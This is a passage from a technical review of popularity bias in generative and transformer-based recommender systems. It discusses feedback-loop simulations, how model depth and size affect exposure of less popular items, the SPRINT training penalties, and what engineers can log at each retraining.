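Yang, Sun and colleagues also used entropy to measure the variety of tokens within each user's list. For TIGER, entropy fell by 53.6% at the first token position, 40.4% at the second and 13.4% at the third. OneRec's drops were smaller overall and more even, at 18.4%, 18.9% and 13.4%. They conclude that feedback first narrows the range of broad item groups the model considers, while variety within those groups remains.

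Some of the variety at the last position is unavoidable. A list can't contain the same item twice, so if all five items start with the same two tokens, their third tokens must differ. High variety there is therefore weak evidence that TIGER still explores. The first-token figures don't have this problem, and they fit the earlier finding that beam search drops many tail items in its first two steps. Once ten tokens dominate the first position, an item that starts with any other token needs a strong match to the user's history to stay in the search.

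### Text-based and interaction-based IDs in the loop

In RecLoop, Yang, Sun and colleagues compared IDs built from product titles and descriptions with IDs built from the item embeddings of a trained SASRec model. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since both sets used the same tokenizer, number of tokens and codebook size.

On office products, TIGER with interaction-based IDs ended up generating substantially fewer different complete IDs than TIGER with text-based IDs. The proposed explanation is that SASRec's embeddings already contain popularity, so the tokenizer puts popular items close together and the loop then reinforces those groups. This is plausible, because popular items tend to have longer embeddings, and a tokenizer that compares vectors by distance will treat items with embeddings of similar length as similar.

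However, the kind of ID made little difference to OneRec on office products. On toys, OneRec instead lost less variety at the later positions with interaction-based IDs than with text-based ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest that text-based IDs group similar toys so tightly that the loop confines users to one niche, but they did not test this. The evidence that interaction-based IDs are riskier comes from only one model on one dataset, so an engineer choosing between the two would have to compare them on the platform's own data.

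### How far to trust simulated shoppers

Nobody has checked RecLoop's simulated users against the behaviour of real customers on the same data. The simulated users had to choose one of five products even if none appealed to them, and they could not search, browse or leave. All new interactions therefore came from the recommender, which is when the feedback loop is strongest.

Yang, Sun and colleagues also ran each setting only once. On toys, OneRec's overlap rose from 0.048 to 0.103 by the fourth cycle and then fell to 0.057. That swing is larger than the gap between any two systems at the end, so a second run could easily change the final order for toys. The gap between SASRec and OneRec on office products is more convincing because it is three times as large. The sizes of these effects are little evidence of what would happen on a real platform, but concentration rose in all eight combinations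 of system and dataset.

### Larger transformers can favour popular items more

In *The Pitfall of Scaling Up* (2026), Yang, Pan and colleagues examined model size without any feedback loop. They trained SASRec++, an improved version of SASRec, on 20 million film ratings at seven sizes. The smallest had one layer and 50,000 parameters, excluding item embeddings, and the largest had 12 layers and 340 million parameters. They measured bias by the share of top recommendations that went to the least popular 95% of films.

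Accuracy improved as the models grew. The tail's share also rose up to 18.9 million parameters, then dropped clearly in the models with 130 million and 340 million. The paper's summary that scaling amplifies popularity bias is therefore accurate only above 18.9 million parameters.

Yang, Pan and colleagues varied the number of layers from 1 to 16 while keeping the vectors at 512 numbers. As the model got deeper, tail items got less exposure. Beyond eight layers, accuracy stopped improving and sometimes fell.

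Their explanation builds on the spectral account in the section on softmax, in which the strongest layer of the score table follows popularity. (A layer of the score table is a mathematical component, not a layer of the transformer.) They measured how much of the table's total strength, as the sum of squared singular values, lay in this first component:

| Transformer layers | Films (MovieLens-1M) | Beauty products |
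|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 91.1% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 76.1% |

Growth in the first component is a reasonable warning sign of popularity bias, because its item weights followed popularity closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for films. But these percentages don't measure the share of recommendations that popularity decides. Adding the same number to every score would strengthen the first component without changing anyone's ranking, and on the film data, SASRec++ still gave the least popular 80% of films 22% of the top places.

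### Why depth might matter

Yang, Pan and colleagues trace the growth to the two main parts of a transformer layer, one of which is attention. If every layer strengthens the same popularity-related direction, the effects multiply. For example, if each layer multiplies that direction by 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged, it is 1.44 times as strong relative to the others after two layers and 4.3 times as strong after eight.

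The paper reports that the top 20% of films received 75.4% of the attention, and presents this as evidence that attention favours popular items. But those films also account for 62.6% of the interactions in the dataset, so most of the attention they receive reflects how often they occur in users' histories. Their share of attention exceeds their share of interactions by about 13 percentage points.

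The other part is the feed-forward network, a series of matrix multiplications applied after attention. For a chain of L matrices, an earlier mathematical result gives the speed at which training changes each singular value σ of their product:

speed = L × σ^(2 − 2/L) × (push from the loss)

With one matrix, σ drops out of the formula, so strong and weak directions grow at the same speed if the loss pushes them equally. With two matrices, a direction that is twice as strong grows twice as fast, and with eight it grows 3.4 times as fast. A deep model therefore learns its dominant pattern first and has more trouble learning the weaker patterns that reflect individual taste.

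An experiment supports both arguments, although they leave out the transformer's non-linear functions and the shortcuts that carry information past each layer. Removing six attention blocks from an eight-layer model reduced the first component's share for films from 99.9% to 82.6%. Removing six feed-forward blocks instead reduced it to 84.9%.

### The remedy, and what it did for TIGER

Yang, Pan and colleagues' remedy, SPRINT, adds two penalties to the training loss. One grows when a single past item receives a very large total amount of attention, and the other grows with the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Training takes about 3% longer. They also applied SPRINT to TIGER and LETTER, so the results are directly relevant to semantic IDs. The tail is the least popular 80% of items.

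| Data and system | NDCG, top 5 | With SPRINT | Tail's share of top places | With SPRINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec++ | 0.0248 | 0.0355 | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| Beauty, TIGER | 0.0306 | 0.0343 | 10.8% | 16.1% |
| Beauty, LETTER | 0.0301 | 0.0324 | 6.0% | 12.2% |
| Toys, SASRec++ | 0.0314 | 0.0421 | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Toys, TIGER | 0.0318 | 0.0328 | 20.6% | 26.0% |
| Toys, LETTER | 0.0330 | 0.0341 | 21.6% | 26.7% |

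SPRINT raised both accuracy and tail exposure in all six cases, which few of the corrections in earlier sections did. The result suggests that the uncorrected models were using popularity where they could have used the user's history. However, accuracy improved much less for the generative systems.

In the table, TIGER and LETTER also gave tail items far fewer top places than SASRec++ did. On beauty products, TIGER's tail share was less than half as large. This agrees with the earlier evidence that generative systems favour popular items more, but it can't isolate the effect of semantic IDs, because the team trained SASRec++ with a yes-or-no loss and 16 sampled negatives per choice instead of full softmax. The choice of negatives alone can change how much popularity bias a model learns. The team also did not vary the size of TIGER or LETTER, so it is unknown whether those systems get worse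 as they get deeper.

### Two results that point the other way

RecLoop tests OneRec with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the toys dataset. After 15 cycles, the largest model still used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 tokens at the three positions, while the smallest used only 63, 119 and 70. The largest model also used its tokens more evenly. Its entropy at the first position was equivalent to about 100 equally common tokens, compared with about 40 for the smallest. The differences were smaller on office products.

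The other result comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained LC-Rec on musical instrument data with four sizes of the language model Qwen3. The figures are for lists of ten items.

| Parameters | Average popularity | MGU | Tail hits | Overall hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 404 | 0.355 | 0.21% | 9.83% |
| 1.7 billion | 386 | 0.351 | 0.33% | 10.25% |
| 4 billion | 301 | 0.330 | 0.74% | 11.12% |
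| 8 billion | 269 | 0.314 | 0.92% | 11.70% |

Average popularity fell by a third, while MGU, the gap between places and past interactions, fell only from 0.355 to 0.314. With items split into only a head and a tail, that drop in MGU means about 4% of all places moved from head to tail. If those places had belonged to head items of average popularity, the move would have lowered average popularity by at most 17 interactions, but it fell by 135. Most of the fall therefore probably came from the larger model recommending less popular items within the head. That benefits items just below the top but does little for the other 80% of the catalogue.

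Using a larger model also did less for tail items than using better identifiers. Ghost, whose tail items inherit tokens from head items, found the right tail item in 1.48% of tests with the smallest language model. LC-Rec did so in 0.92% of tests with a model 13 times as large, although its overall accuracy was higher. Ghost's rate rose to 2.28% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Can the results on size be reconciled?

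Some of the disagreement comes from the papers' different measures. RecLoop counts how many tokens are in use, including any that the model generates only once. A model could keep 233 tokens in use and still give nearly all its places to a few items. Yang, Sun and colleagues do not report how exposure was divided among items at each model size, so their result doesn't show that larger models give tail items more places.

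The measures can't explain the conflict between SASRec++ and LC-Rec, since both results concern the tail's share of places. That share fell in the largest SASRec++ models and rose slightly in the larger LC-Rec models. Nor did the loop cause it, because neither experiment involved repeated retraining. The explanation has to lie in the models or the data, which differ in at least three ways:

- **Depth and width.** A deeper model strengthens the popularity pattern, while a wider one has more room for differences in taste. SASRec++ lost tail exposure steadily when only depth grew, but at first gained some when depth and width grew together. Between the smallest and largest versions of LC-Rec, the history vector grows from 1,024 numbers to 4,096.
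- **Earlier training.** The language models behind LC-Rec and OneRec had already learned from large amounts of text. SASRec++ learned only from the interaction log, where obscure items leave few examples, so its extra capacity had less to work with.
- **The training loss.** SASRec++ compared each choice with a few sampled negatives, while LC-Rec used cross-entropy over tokens.

Depth is the only one of these factors that researchers have varied on its own, and only in models that score whole items. A useful experiment would train one generative recommender at several depths with the width fixed, then at several widths with the depth fixed, both with and without earlier training on text. Until someone does this, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how biased a model will be. Engineers who want a larger model have some reason to add width before depth. They also have good reason to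 measure how often the model shows less popular items at each size.

### Do corrections last?

A correction that works on a fixed log might weaken as the system retrains. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tests this by simulating 50 rounds of retraining with eight conventional algorithms and four datasets, repeating each simulation five times. It covers two methods that reorder a finished list. xQuAD moves tail items up, while Calibration brings the list closer to the mix of popular and obscure items in the user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each method acts.

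Without correction, recommendations became more concentrated over time for almost every algorithm, as in RecLoop. On MovieLens-1M, both corrections kept reducing the average popularity of recommended films for all 50 rounds, but only weights of 0.6 and 0.8 had a noticeable effect. On Epinions, a much sparser dataset of product reviews, the corrections often had little effect even at those weights. xQuAD was often better than Calibration at getting tail items into the lists.

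These corrections may be less durable with real users than in the simulation. Each simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items completely at random, so a list with 30% tail items produced about 30% tail choices, and the next model learned from those. If real users were half as likely to choose a given tail item as a given head item, the same list would produce only 18% tail choices, and training on those choices would shift the next model back towards head items.

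Holzleitner and colleagues also reapplied the correction in every round, so their result shows that it keeps working during use but doesn't show that the log stays balanced after the correction stops. They did not test generative models, and the studies of CRAB, Ghost and ReSID did not follow those systems through repeated retraining.

Corrections to the loss also need updating. Logit adjustment uses each item's share of the interaction log, which changes as the log grows. After the first round of the six-item loop, A has 120 interactions and B still has 6, so A's advantage in log popularity has grown from 2.12 to 3.00. Keeping the old counts would leave 0.88 of that advantage uncorrected.

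### What to log at each retraining

The most important precaution is to keep a copy of the log from before the system started to influence it. In the six-item example, A's group unfairness starts at +0.20. After one round, A has 60% of the log. If the retrained system still gives A 70 places, its group unfairness is +0.10 measured against the updated log, but still +0.20 measured against the original. Without the original log, the bias would seem to have halved even though the recommendations are the same.

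Average popularity has the opposite problem, because it rises as the log grows. In the Epinions simulation, 50 rounds added 424,250 interactions to the original 300,017. Average popularity would have risen by 141% even if every item had kept the same share of choices and recommendations. Dividing average popularity by the average number of interactions per item in the catalogue removes this effect.

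At each retraining, an engineer should record:

- the items each user saw, their positions, and whether each new choice came from a recommendation, search or another source;
- signed group unfairness for head and tail, against both the current log and the original one, with the same items in each group throughout;
- the Gini coefficient, coverage and overlap between users' lists, since lists can stay distinct while exposure concentrates;
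- the share of output that goes to the ten most common tokens at each position, and the number of tokens in use, together with the version of the token table;
- the number of hits, and the rate at which users choose items they are shown, for head and tail separately;
- the model's depth, width and random seed, and the settings of any correction.

These records will show that exposure is changing, but users' tastes may be changing too. To separate the two effects, the engineer can train a second copy of the model without the choices that came from recommendations, then compare both copies' lists for the same users. If only the regular model's lists have moved further towards the most popular items, retraining on its own recommendations is the likely cause. The second copy needs enough choices from search and browsing, so a platform where nearly all choices come from the recommender would have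 to reserve a small share of recommendation slots for randomly chosen items and train the copy on users' choices from those slots.
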